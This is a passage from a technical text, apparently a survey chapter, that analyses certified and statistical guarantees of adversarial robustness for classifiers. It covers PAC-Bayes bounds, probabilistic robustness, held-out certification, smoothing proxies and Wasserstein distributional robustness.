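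### A flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions

The average can be a very poor guide if someone chooses the perturbation deliberately. Suppose an input with 3,072 values lies 0.1 from a flat decision boundary, and we add Gaussian noise with a typical length of 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 1/√3072 ≈ 0.018 in every direction. It changes the prediction only if its component towards the boundary exceeds 0.1, or about 5.5 standard deviations, which happens about 1.5 times in 100 million.

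An adversary can point the whole perturbation in the perpendicular direction, so it needs a length of only 0.1, a tenth of the noise's length. If every input is like this one and the classifier labels them all correctly, its statistically robust risk is 0.0000015%, while its robust risk at any radius above 0.1 is 100%.

Testing with noise would not reveal the problem, because the expected number of errors in 50,000 noisy images is less than 0.001. The noise would need a length of about 2.4 to cross the boundary 1% of the time, which is 24 times the length an adversary needs. Randomized smoothing does derive a worst-case guarantee from averages over noise, but the guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, not to the original classifier.

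### Sampling perturbations near an attack

The noise does not have to be spread evenly around the input. Viallard and colleagues let the perturbation distribution depend on the example, so it can concentrate where adversarial examples are likely. They define two risks for a majority vote:

- The **averaged risk** is the probability that the vote is wrong on a new example after one random perturbation.
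- The **averaged-max risk** is the probability that at least one of k independent random perturbations makes the vote wrong.

With k = 1 the two are equal. Increasing k can only raise the chance of finding an error, and if every sampled perturbation is one that the adversary could have chosen, the chance never exceeds the robust risk:

averaged risk ≤ averaged-max risk with k samples ≤ robust risk

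The averaged-max risk approaches the robust risk very slowly when errors are rare. At the flat boundary above, 100 noise samples have a 1.5 in a million chance of including an error, and it takes about 46 million samples to raise that chance to 50%.

#### The missing term

An upper bound on the averaged risk is a bound on the smallest of these three numbers, so it doesn't limit the robust risk. Viallard and colleagues therefore add a term for the difference. Let Δ be the distribution of randomly perturbed examples and Π the distribution of examples after the worst perturbation. The total variation distance TV(Π, Δ) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The robust risk is the probability under Π that the vote is wrong, and the averaged risk is the probability of the same event under Δ. Hence

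robust risk ≤ averaged risk + TV(Π, Δ)

The distance is small if random perturbations usually resemble the worst ones. At the flat boundary, the vote is wrong with probability 1 under Π and almost never under Δ, so the distance is practically 1 and the inequality gives no useful bound.

Computing the distance requires knowing Π, which depends on the worst perturbation of every example, so it requires the maximization that averaging was supposed to avoid. Mustafa and colleagues object that this distance is "very hard to estimate in practice" and conclude that the method gives no guarantee on the robust risk. The inequality is correct, but it can't be used as a certificate without a bound on the distance.

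#### A hundred versions of one image

The PAC-Bayes theorem of Viallard and colleagues uses several perturbed versions of each training image. These versions are not independent, because they share an original, and a vote that misclassifies one will probably misclassify others. 5,000 images with 100 perturbations each therefore cannot be treated as 500,000 independent examples.

The proof divides the 500,000 examples into 100 groups, each with one version of every original, so the 5,000 images within a group are independent. A theorem for data with this kind of dependence then combines the groups and gives a bound with a sample size of 5,000. At 95% confidence and zero divergence from the prior, the square-root form of the bound adds 3.4 percentage points. Incorrectly treating all 500,000 examples as independent would add only 0.4.

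The averaged-max risk needs a different proof because it contains a maximum. Taking each voter's largest loss over an image's 100 perturbations gives that voter one number per original image. These numbers are independent across images, so an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound applies.

Both theorems bound an average over individual voters, so a bound for the majority vote again needs a factor of two.

#### The computed bounds

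Viallard and colleagues tested votes of differentiable decision trees, which gradient descent can train, on pairs of similar classes from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. To sample perturbations, they attacked a preliminary vote with projected gradient descent (PGD) and added uniform noise of up to 0.01 to each pixel value of the result. They therefore averaged over small variations of one attack, which is a much harder test than averaging over the whole ball.

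For telling the digit 1 from 7 at an ℓ2 radius of 1, with voters that answer only +1 or −1, the results were:

| Training | Test error under PGD | Averaged risk on test images | Bound on averaged risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 24.5% | 26.3% | 57.7% |
| Uniform noise | 15.1% | 15.1% | 35.5% |
| PGD plus noise | 2.8% | 2.1% | 6.5% |

Training for the averaged-max risk with the same PGD defence gave a test value of 2.5%, and the tighter of the two bounds was 13.7%. All the bounds for these voters were below 100%. But with real-valued voters, the looser bound exceeded 100% in every scenario with an attack, because the worst perturbation differed between voters.

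Viallard and colleagues also describe their bounds as guarantees on the usual robust risk, because the measured error under PGD and a similar attack stayed below them. But an attack gives only a lower bound on the robust risk. The averaged risk should not exceed the robust risk, yet in the first row of the table it is higher than the error under PGD. Either PGD failed to find some adversarial examples, or the added noise took some perturbations outside the radius.

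### Ignoring a small share of perturbations

Between the average and the maximum lies a loss that tolerates a few bad perturbations. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, fix a tolerance ρ and count an example as an error only if more than a share ρ of random perturbations make the classifier wrong:

loss = 1 if P( f(x + δ) ≠ y ) > ρ, and 0 otherwise

Here δ is the random perturbation. With ρ = 1%, the classifier has to be right on at least 99% of the perturbations. The motivation is that adversarial training may greatly reduce accuracy in order to handle very rare perturbations.

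They study linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes, with perturbations spread uniformly over an ℓ2 ball. For any fixed ρ above zero, they prove that the extra error from requiring robustness shrinks like 1/√d as the dimension d grows. With a true worst-case requirement, the extra error does not vanish. They present this as a way to avoid the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

The geometry behind the proof makes the requirement weak in high dimensions. In a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, only 1% of the volume lies more than 0.042 from the centre in any given direction. A linear classifier that is right on 99% of perturbations in this ball therefore has a worst-case guarantee only up to a radius of about 0.042. For the weak-features classifier of Tsipras and colleagues, an adversary with an ℓ2 radius of 1 raises the error rate from 0.13% to 2.3%. The requirement with ρ = 1%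 is so much weaker that it raises the error rate only to about 0.15%.

Training with this loss directly is hard because it jumps from 0 to 1. Robey and colleagues instead minimize the average loss over the share ρ of perturbations with the highest loss. This average is at least as large as the loss that only a share ρ of perturbations exceed, and gradient descent can minimize it from samples.

On CIFAR-10, their network classified 93.8% of clean test images correctly. Under uniform random noise of up to 8/255, it was right on at least 99% of perturbations for 88.6% of the images, compared with 82.9% for the best adversarially trained network. But under a PGD attack with the same limit, its accuracy was 0.7%, compared with 50.0% for the adversarially trained network. So for nearly nine in ten images, at most 1% of random perturbations caused errors, yet PGD almost always found a perturbation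 that did.

### Which relaxations can a class learn?

Robey and colleagues also prove that, for some classes, learning with a tolerance takes a constant number of examples, while worst-case learning takes a number that grows as the tolerance shrinks. In their abstract, they state more broadly that probabilistically robust learning has the same sample complexity as ordinary learning. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which includes this work, repeats the broader claim.

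The broader claim does not hold for every class. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2022) shows that for every tolerance ρ below 100%, there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner (one that must choose its predictor from the class) can learn from any number of examples. Such classes also exist for the worst-case loss.

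The construction adapts the earlier one with dog photographs. Every classifier now answers "cat" on a shared region that fills a share ρ of each ball, the most the loss tolerates. Instead of single "cat" points, each classifier has its own tiny "cat" regions, which push the share above ρ on exactly its subset of the photographs. Each classifier therefore incurs a loss on a different subset, even though the classifiers differ only on tiny regions.

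#### Removing the jump

The problem disappears if the loss changes gradually with the share of bad perturbations. One example used by Raman and colleagues is

loss = the smaller of 1 and (share of perturbations that cause an error) / ρ

At ρ = 1, the loss is the ordinary average over perturbations. As ρ falls towards 0, it becomes stricter and approaches the worst case, ignoring perturbations with probability zero.

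They prove that for any fixed ρ above zero, a learner that minimizes this loss on the sample succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension. Applying one fixed perturbation to all the training inputs gives another sample, on which the class has its ordinary complexity. Averaging over perturbations cannot raise the complexity above the average complexity on these perturbed samples. Dividing by ρ makes the loss steeper and multiplies the complexity by at most 1/ρ.

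For a given accuracy, the theorem's sample size therefore grows roughly like 1/ρ². With ρ = 1%, it is about 10,000 times the sample size for the plain average. To catch the errors at the flat boundary, ρ would have to be as small as 1.5 in 100 million, which would multiply the sample size by more than 10¹⁵. The theorem gives a useful sample size only when ρ is fairly large.

#### What adversarial training guarantees

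The gradual loss also gives a guarantee for adversarial training. It is never smaller than the loss with tolerance ρ, because both equal 1 when the share of bad perturbations exceeds ρ. It is never larger than the robust loss, because the robust loss is already 1 if any perturbation causes an error. Applying the ordinary bound to the gradual loss gives, with high probability,

risk with tolerance ρ ≤ R̂_ε(f) + (ordinary complexity term)/ρ + (confidence term)

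The right-hand side contains the robust loss on the training sample, but the complexity term is the same as without an adversary. Raman and colleagues use this to prove that, with enough examples, minimizing the robust loss on the sample yields a classifier whose risk with tolerance ρ is at most slightly above the lowest robust risk in the class. This holds for any perturbation distribution fixed in advance, even for classes in which no proper learner can achieve a low robust risk.

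This is of little use as a numerical bound for image classifiers. The VC bound is vacuous even for linear ones, and dividing its complexity term by ρ = 1% makes that term a hundred times larger.

Raman and colleagues recover a worst-case guarantee by training against a larger set of perturbations than the one used for testing. They require that whenever a perturbation in the smaller set causes an error, a ball of nearby perturbations with some radius r does too. Checking a finite grid of perturbations is then enough to detect every error, and the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of grid points.

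In 3,072 dimensions, if r equals the perturbation radius used for testing, the grid needs at least 3³⁰⁷² points. The logarithm of this number is about 3,400, so the theorem requires thousands of times as many examples as ordinary learning. This greatly overestimates the number needed for half-spaces, which satisfy the condition, because Cullina and colleagues showed that an adversary does not raise their VC dimension.

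## Testing on held-out data, and what an average leaves open to an attacker

The bounds so far use the training data. A simpler way to get a guarantee about new inputs is to set some data aside before training and certify the trained network on it. This works for any network that a verifier can handle, and it usually gives a tighter bound.

### Certifying a finished network

Suppose a verifier proves that a network is correct and robust at radius ε on 6,000 of 10,000 test images. If nobody changed the network or the radius after seeing these images, the results behave like tosses of one biased coin, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with no complexity term. Only an overestimate would do harm here, so we can use the one-sided bound, which has no factor of 2 inside the logarithm. The margin to subtract from the measured 60% is √(ln(1/0.05)/20,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. With 95% confidence,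 the network's expected robustness is at least 58.8%.

The PAC-Bayes bound with the same sample loss of 40%, a divergence of 1,000 and 50,000 training examples guarantees only 50%.

Attacking the same images gives an upper bound on expected robustness. If the network withstands the attack on 7,000 of them, the bound is 71.2%, again with 95% confidence. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, note that the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is often large and that few networks make real progress on both. They also warn that ranking networks by accuracy under attack may misorder them, especially if the attack was used in training.

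In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. In the same year, Altstidl and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of about 42% at the same radius. The two figures come from different networks, so together they do not give upper and lower bounds for either network's robustness, and later work may have surpassed both. Researchers have compared methods on the same CIFAR-10 test images for years, so a strict guarantee would need new images.

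### Estimating the expected distance

The same method works for the average distance to the nearest change of prediction if we cap each distance at some R. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any quantity between 0 and R, with the added term multiplied by R. If the certified distances of 10,000 test images, capped at R = 1, average 0.50, then the true average of the capped distances is at least 0.488 with 95% confidence.

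The uncut mean has no comparable guarantee, because a few inputs that the sample misses can dominate it. Suppose one input in a million lies at a distance of 10 billion from the boundary. A sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing no such input, yet these inputs add 10,000 to the mean. The sample therefore gives no upper bound on the uncut mean, but the lower bound of 0.488 still holds, because cutting distances off can only lower their average.

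Setting R to 55, the largest possible ℓ2 distance between 32 by 32 colour images, would make the added term about 0.68, which is more than the average distance in this example.

### What a bound from the training set adds

A training-set bound needs no separate data, which matters most when data are scarce. A hospital with 500 scans that sets 100 aside has 400 left for training, and at 95% confidence Hoeffding's inequality adds 12.2 percentage points to the error measured on the 100. But a PAC-Bayes bound is also loose with so few scans. Even using all 500, at the same confidence, its square-root form adds less than 12.2 points only if the divergence from the prior is below about 8. Few neural networks can learn much within that limit unless the prior comes from other data.

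A second advantage is that training can minimize a PAC-Bayes bound directly, whereas a test set used to guide training no longer gives an unbiased estimate. A third is that a bound can help explain robustness. A test result of 58.8% does not show why the network is that robust or how to make it more robust. A complexity term at least suggests a possible cause, though a vacuous bound gives little support for it.

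Generalization bounds are looser than a held-out test, and the ones that are not vacuous require a network with random weights and a vote over noisy inputs. The held-out test is the better certificate for someone who has a finished network and enough fresh data.

### A guarantee for each level of confidence

The 58.8% is an average over all inputs, but a user who gets a single prediction usually also sees the network's confidence in it, such as the softmax probability of the predicted class. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri et al., 2025) uses held-out data to bound how robust predictions are at each level of confidence.

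The analysis starts from a "robustness oracle", a procedure that returns the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different prediction. Each held-out input becomes a point in a plane, with its distance on one axis and the network's confidence on the other. Suppose the claim is that every prediction with confidence at least κ has a distance of at least r. The inputs that violate it lie in the corner of the plane where confidence is at least κ and distance is below r. If no held-out input falls in that corner, the corner probably contains few inputs.

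For one corner chosen in advance, about 53,000 inputs are enough. If the corner had a probability of 0.01% or more, a sample of this size would miss it at most 0.5% of the time. But Blohm and colleagues choose their corners after seeing the points, so their statement has to hold for all corners at once. This calls for a uniform bound over corners, whose VC dimension is only 2. To see why it is not 3, take any three points, and consider a corner that contains both the point with the greatest distance and the point with the lowest confidence. It must also contain the third point, so no corner can pick out those two alone. (If one point has both properties, every corner that contains it contains all three.)

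Covering all corners raises the required sample size to 989,534. This size does not depend on the number of weights, pixels or classes, because the network is already fixed and only maps each input to a point in the plane. The theorem therefore only has to cover a very simple family of regions.

For each κ, the certified distance is the smallest distance among sample inputs with confidence κ or more. With 99% statistical confidence, fewer than 1% of future inputs with confidence κ or more have a smaller distance. This holds for every κ up to a limit, which is set so that at least 1% of inputs exceed it. The bound of 1% on smaller distances comes from dividing the corner's probability, 0.01%, by the minimum share of inputs above the limit, 1%.

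This method has some weaknesses. A single fragile input among a million lowers the certified distance for every confidence level up to that input's own. The violations may also cluster, so inputs with confidence just above κ could fail more than 1% of the time. The distance measures how far an input can move before the prediction changes, so a confidently wrong answer can count as very robust.

#### What the oracle changes

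Distances computed by a verifier are lower bounds on the true distances, so the guarantee covers every perturbation. The theorem also holds for distances found by an attack, but its guarantee then covers only the same attack on future inputs.

Blohm and colleagues tested both kinds of oracle on 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with up to 9.5 million weights. Half were trained normally and half with TRADES. The verifier could not handle the largest networks, so their guarantees depend on projected gradient descent. One run on an adversarially trained network of this size took about five hours.

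In 211 of 230 runs, the 10,000 test images were consistent with the guarantee at every confidence level. Most of the failures were small. The worst violation rate was 1.7%, where the guarantee allowed 1%.

These experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions, though. Neither data set has a million spare images, so Blohm and colleagues added Gaussian noise to validation images to make more. They prove a version of the theorem for samples from a slightly wrong distribution, in which the total variation distance Λ between the two distributions enters the bound:

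(0.0001 + Λ) / (0.01 − Λ)

This is 1% at Λ = 0, 12% at Λ = 0.001, and reaches 100% at about Λ = 0.005. Noisy copies of a few thousand images probably differ from fresh clean images by much more than that. The 211 consistent runs are therefore good evidence that the method works in practice, but the formal guarantee does not apply to them.

### Cheap certificates that fail at a known rate

A deployed system may need to decide, for each input, whether to trust the prediction. Randomized smoothing can do this, but it takes thousands of runs of the network per input. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace it with a proxy that takes one run and tolerates occasional errors. The proxy accepts an input if the network's score on a single noisy copy exceeds a threshold.

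The threshold is set by running the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 held-out inputs, which need no labels. An adversary can change the prediction only on inputs without a certificate, so only those can lead to false approvals. The threshold must be high enough that the proxy rarely approves them.

The goal is for the adversary to get at most 5% of all future inputs approved with a changed prediction. The calibration target must be lower, because the adversary's perturbation can also make approval more likely. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.14 can raise a probability of 2.7% to 5%, so the rate on clean calibration inputs must stay below 2.7%. At a radius of 0.5 the limit is 0.4%, and at 0.75 it is 0.08%. The calibration rule adds one imaginary false approval as a safety margin, so meeting the 0.08% limit takes at least 1,200 calibration inputs. This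 would explain why the basic method's ImageNet results stop at a radius of 0.5.

For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the results were:

| ℓ2 radius | Certified by smoothing | Approved by the proxy | Measured false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% |

The proxy takes one run to approve or reject an input, compared with 1,950 for smoothing, although this version of the system still uses 50 runs to choose the label. Another option is to run the full certificate on every input the proxy rejects. At a radius of 0.14, this combination approves 72.4% of inputs and takes about 40% as many runs as smoothing alone.

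Zargarbashi and colleagues call their guarantee marginal because it is an average over future inputs, calibration samples and noise. The rate of false approvals can therefore be higher for some classes than for others, and an unlucky calibration sample can push it above 5%. The 5% is also a share of all inputs, not of approved ones. At a radius of 0.14, where the proxy approves 56.1% of inputs, the guarantee would permit nearly 9% of approvals to be false.

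The guarantee limits how often a system is wrong when it labels an input safe, which for many uses is more practical to know than whether the network is robust. It does not imply robustness, since a proxy that approves no inputs also meets it.

### One network or one training method

A held-out certificate applies to one set of weights. Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about a training method, but the same method can produce networks with very different certified robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed. They stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% test accuracy, then ran a leading verifier on the same 100 test images for every network.

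At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between seeds, while ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. On a second data set, used to classify photographs of the surface of Mars by whether they show frost, the standard deviation of certified robustness reached 11.8 points.

Le and Cao compare this with 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness without confidence intervals. The largest improvement is 9.85 points, less than either standard deviation. This is a reasonable warning, but the comparison isn't a fair test because Le and Cao's networks had ordinary training, which doesn't aim for robustness, and the variation was largest at radii where about half of the certificates fail. Networks trained to be certifiable may vary much less. Still, with a standard deviation of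 28.9 points, the average over ten seeds is uncertain by about 9 points, so a claim about a method needs more than one network.

Le and Cao advise against simply keeping the seed with the most certificates. They split the 100 images into halves and found that a network's results on one half predicted its results on the other very well for MNIST but only weakly for the Mars images. The small sample could explain much of the difference. With 50 images, chance can move the share of images certified for a network by about 7 percentage points, and at most radii the seeds for the Mars data differed by only about 6.

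Choosing a seed is legitimate if the final certificate accounts for the choice. For the best of ten networks, Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound adds 16.3 points on 100 images and 1.6 points on 10,000. The selected network then has a valid guarantee, regardless of how the other networks perform.

### Language models and random changes to prompts

For large language models, guarantees about a whole population of inputs are much weaker, even without an adversary. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) studies random changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning, such as typing errors or a different layout. It uses three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on classification tasks.

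Such changes scatter the model's output scores and also shift their average, possibly towards the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues estimate this shift and subtract it. Their certificate for a single prompt then requires the right answer's margin to exceed the remaining expected shift plus an allowance for random variation. A further step extends the certificate to new prompts from the same distribution.

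The guaranteed performance on randomly reformatted prompts, averaged over tasks, was between 0.4% and 3.7% for the three unmodified models, and between 8.4% and 37.9% after the correction. The models scored at least 70% on clean prompts in every task, so these guarantees are very conservative. This is probably partly because each task had only about 30 examples for the population certificate. For a sample of 30, Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence requires a margin of 22 points.

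None of this covers an adversary who searches for the most damaging wording.

### An attacker who picks the input

Everything above assumes premise 4 of the transfer argument, that the relevant measure is the average over independently drawn inputs. This average is often the right measure for a fault that affects inputs at random, but an attacker may be able to choose which input to perturb.

Suppose 1% of inputs are vulnerable, so the expected robustness is 99%. An attacker who can try 100 independent inputs finds at least one that is vulnerable with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 tries, the probability is over 99%. An attacker with a copy of the network can make all these tries in private and submit only an input that works, so the owner's logs would contain a single query.

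To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries below 1%, at most about 0.01% of inputs can be vulnerable. Showing this with 95% confidence requires about 30,000 fresh inputs, all certified as robust. No CIFAR-10 network is close to this level at 8/255.

Not every attacker can choose freely among inputs. Someone who wants a particular stop sign misread, or one specific face accepted, has to work with that input or a few versions of it. Expected robustness is closer to the right measure for such an attacker, though the features that led them to target the input may also affect how vulnerable it is.

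A robustness certificate computed for each input on arrival does not rely on the average. If the received input has a certificate at radius ε, every input within ε has the same prediction, including the original that the attacker started from, however the attacker chose it. A proxy's marginal guarantee lacks this property because an attacker can look for inputs that the proxy wrongly approves, so Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the adversary does not control the distribution of clean inputs. The stronger protection requires the system to refuse, or pass to a person, every input without a certificate. In the first example of this section, that would be about 40% of ordinary traffic, even if nobody is attacking.

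### Data that drift away from the sample

The average may also be over the wrong distribution. A network certified on last year's photographs could receive photographs from a new camera this year. One response is to bound the average loss under every distribution close to the original.

The Wasserstein distance measures closeness by the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other, where moving an input has a cost and the total is an average over all inputs. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use the squared ℓ2 distance as the cost and usually forbid changes to the label. They bound the expected loss under every distribution within a cost of b. For any penalty γ ≥ 0,

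worst expected loss within cost b ≤ γb + E[ φ(x, y) ]

where φ(x, y) is the maximum over x′ of ℓ(f(x′), y) − γ‖x′ − x‖².

The inequality follows from the definition of φ. If a shift moves x to x′, the loss at x′ is at most φ(x, y) plus γ times the cost of the move. Averaging over all inputs gives the right-hand side. For continuous losses and costs, the best choice of γ makes the two sides equal.

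This is the transfer argument with φ in place of the robust loss. As before, taking the maximum does not increase the differences between networks, so Sinha and colleagues can use a complexity term based on the ordinary losses.

The maximum is also easier to compute than the one in the robust loss. If the loss is smooth in the input and γ is large enough, subtracting the penalty leaves a function with a single peak, and gradient ascent finds it. A large γ corresponds to a small budget b, so this works only for small shifts. The smoothness requirement also excludes ReLU networks, whose outputs have kinks, so Sinha and colleagues use smooth activations. In their MNIST network, the function had a single peak for 98% of the training images.

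They concede that the complexity term may make the bounds too large for security-critical use. Their plots omit this term, so the curves are not complete risk certificates. Evaluating φ on fresh test data with a fixed γ and applying Hoeffding's inequality avoids the term.

#### How this relates to perturbing each input

If an adversary moves every input by at most ε, the average squared distance moved is at most ε². The robust risk at radius ε is therefore at most the Wasserstein bound with b = ε². The bound can be much larger than the robust risk, because a Wasserstein adversary may move some inputs further than ε if it moves others less.

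For example, suppose a classifier is right on every input and each input lies at distance 1 from the nearest error. At a radius of 0.5, the robust risk is zero. With the same budget of 0.25, a Wasserstein adversary can move a quarter of the inputs by the full distance of 1 and leave the rest alone, giving an error rate of 25%.

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) shows that the two adversaries are the ends of one scale. If the distance between distributions is the largest distance any input moves, rather than the average, the Wasserstein adversary is practically the same as one who perturbs each input within a ball. Averages of higher powers of the distance lie in between, and they penalize long moves more heavily. The worst expected loss falls or stays the same as the power increases.

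These bounds cover slight changes to every picture, such as those from a new camera, or large changes to a small share of pictures, but not every kind of distribution shift. If changing a label has infinite cost, no finite budget covers a shift that makes cats more common. Moving even 1% of inputs by a distance of 10, which could make a picture quite different, has a cost of 1, four times the budget in the example above.

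#### Putting the sampling error into the budget

In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for a bound without a complexity term for the network. They first allow an adversary to move the sample within a Wasserstein budget, and then allow a further change of up to γ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, where γ is here a budget for sampling error. If the resulting set of distributions contains the true distribution after an attack, the worst loss over the set is an upper bound on the robust risk for all networks at once, whatever their size.

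The difficulty now comes from the data rather than the network. The guarantee requires γ to exceed m ln(4/s)/n, where m is the number of small balls of radius s needed to cover all possible inputs. Liu and colleagues point out that image data have far fewer effective dimensions than pixels, about 26 for CIFAR-10.

Even 26 dimensions are too many for a useful bound. A divergence of γ lets the adversary put a share of 1 − e^(−γ) of the probability on the worst input. At γ = 1 this share is 63%, so γ must be well below 1, for example 0.05. With 50,000 examples, m ln(4/s) then has to be below 2,500, which allows at most a few hundred balls, but halving the range in each of 26 dimensions produces 67 million pieces. The theorem is valid but does not certify an image classifier. Liu and colleagues do report that training on the resulting loss reduces robust overfitting.

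Chu's work improves the other part of the calculation, the increase in loss for a given budget. The usual estimate multiplies the budget by the Lipschitz constant of the loss, so it grows linearly without limit. Chu instead finds the largest increase in loss at each distance from the data and uses the lowest concave curve above these values. The curve flattens where the loss stops growing, and it can exist even for losses with no Lipschitz constant.

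This gives a generalization bound only if the budget is large enough for the true distribution to lie within it. With n training examples in d dimensions, the required budget shrinks only as n^(−1/d). For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, which have 3,072 dimensions, this factor is 0.996, so the data hardly reduce the budget. With 26 effective dimensions, the factor would be about 0.66.

### Perturbations outside the ball

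Finally, an attacker need not stay within the norm bound. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a large amount. Shifting a pattern of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes by one pixel changes every value from 0 to 1 or back, although a person would hardly notice. A certificate at 8/255 covers neither change. Mu and Lim similarly argue that formal verification often fails to capture the full range of real-world perturbations.

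For text, a norm is an even poorer measure of realistic changes. Zhou and colleagues found that random typing errors and layout changes lowered a model's performance by up to 62% on some tasks. Certificates exist for text edits, but they are useful only for small numbers of edits. When Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a news classifier, a smoothing certificate covered 89% of inputs against one edit and 15% against five.

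In *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, a 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates are not ready for practical security, partly because a certificate does not distinguish a clean input from an attacked one. An adversary who exceeds the assumed radius can push a picture of a dog deep into the region that the network labels "cat", and the result may receive a valid certificate for "cat". Cullen and colleagues also worry about how users will interpret "guaranteed", and find that practitioners lack clear criteria for choosing between certification methods.

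These are good reasons to state the norm and radius next to every certified number, but weaker reasons to do without certificates. Testing with attacks also assumes a perturbation set. A stronger attack within the same limit can overturn the test result, as happened to PixelDefend, but it cannot overturn a valid certificate. Even a limited guarantee forces the attacker to use larger or different changes, which may be easier to notice or harder to carry out.

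Held-out testing can also cover several perturbation sets at once, if each has a certificate. With 10,000 images, testing one network against five sets instead of one raises the added term only from 1.2 to 1.5 points. The statistics add little difficulty compared with the verification, but neither helps against a kind of change outside the tested sets.
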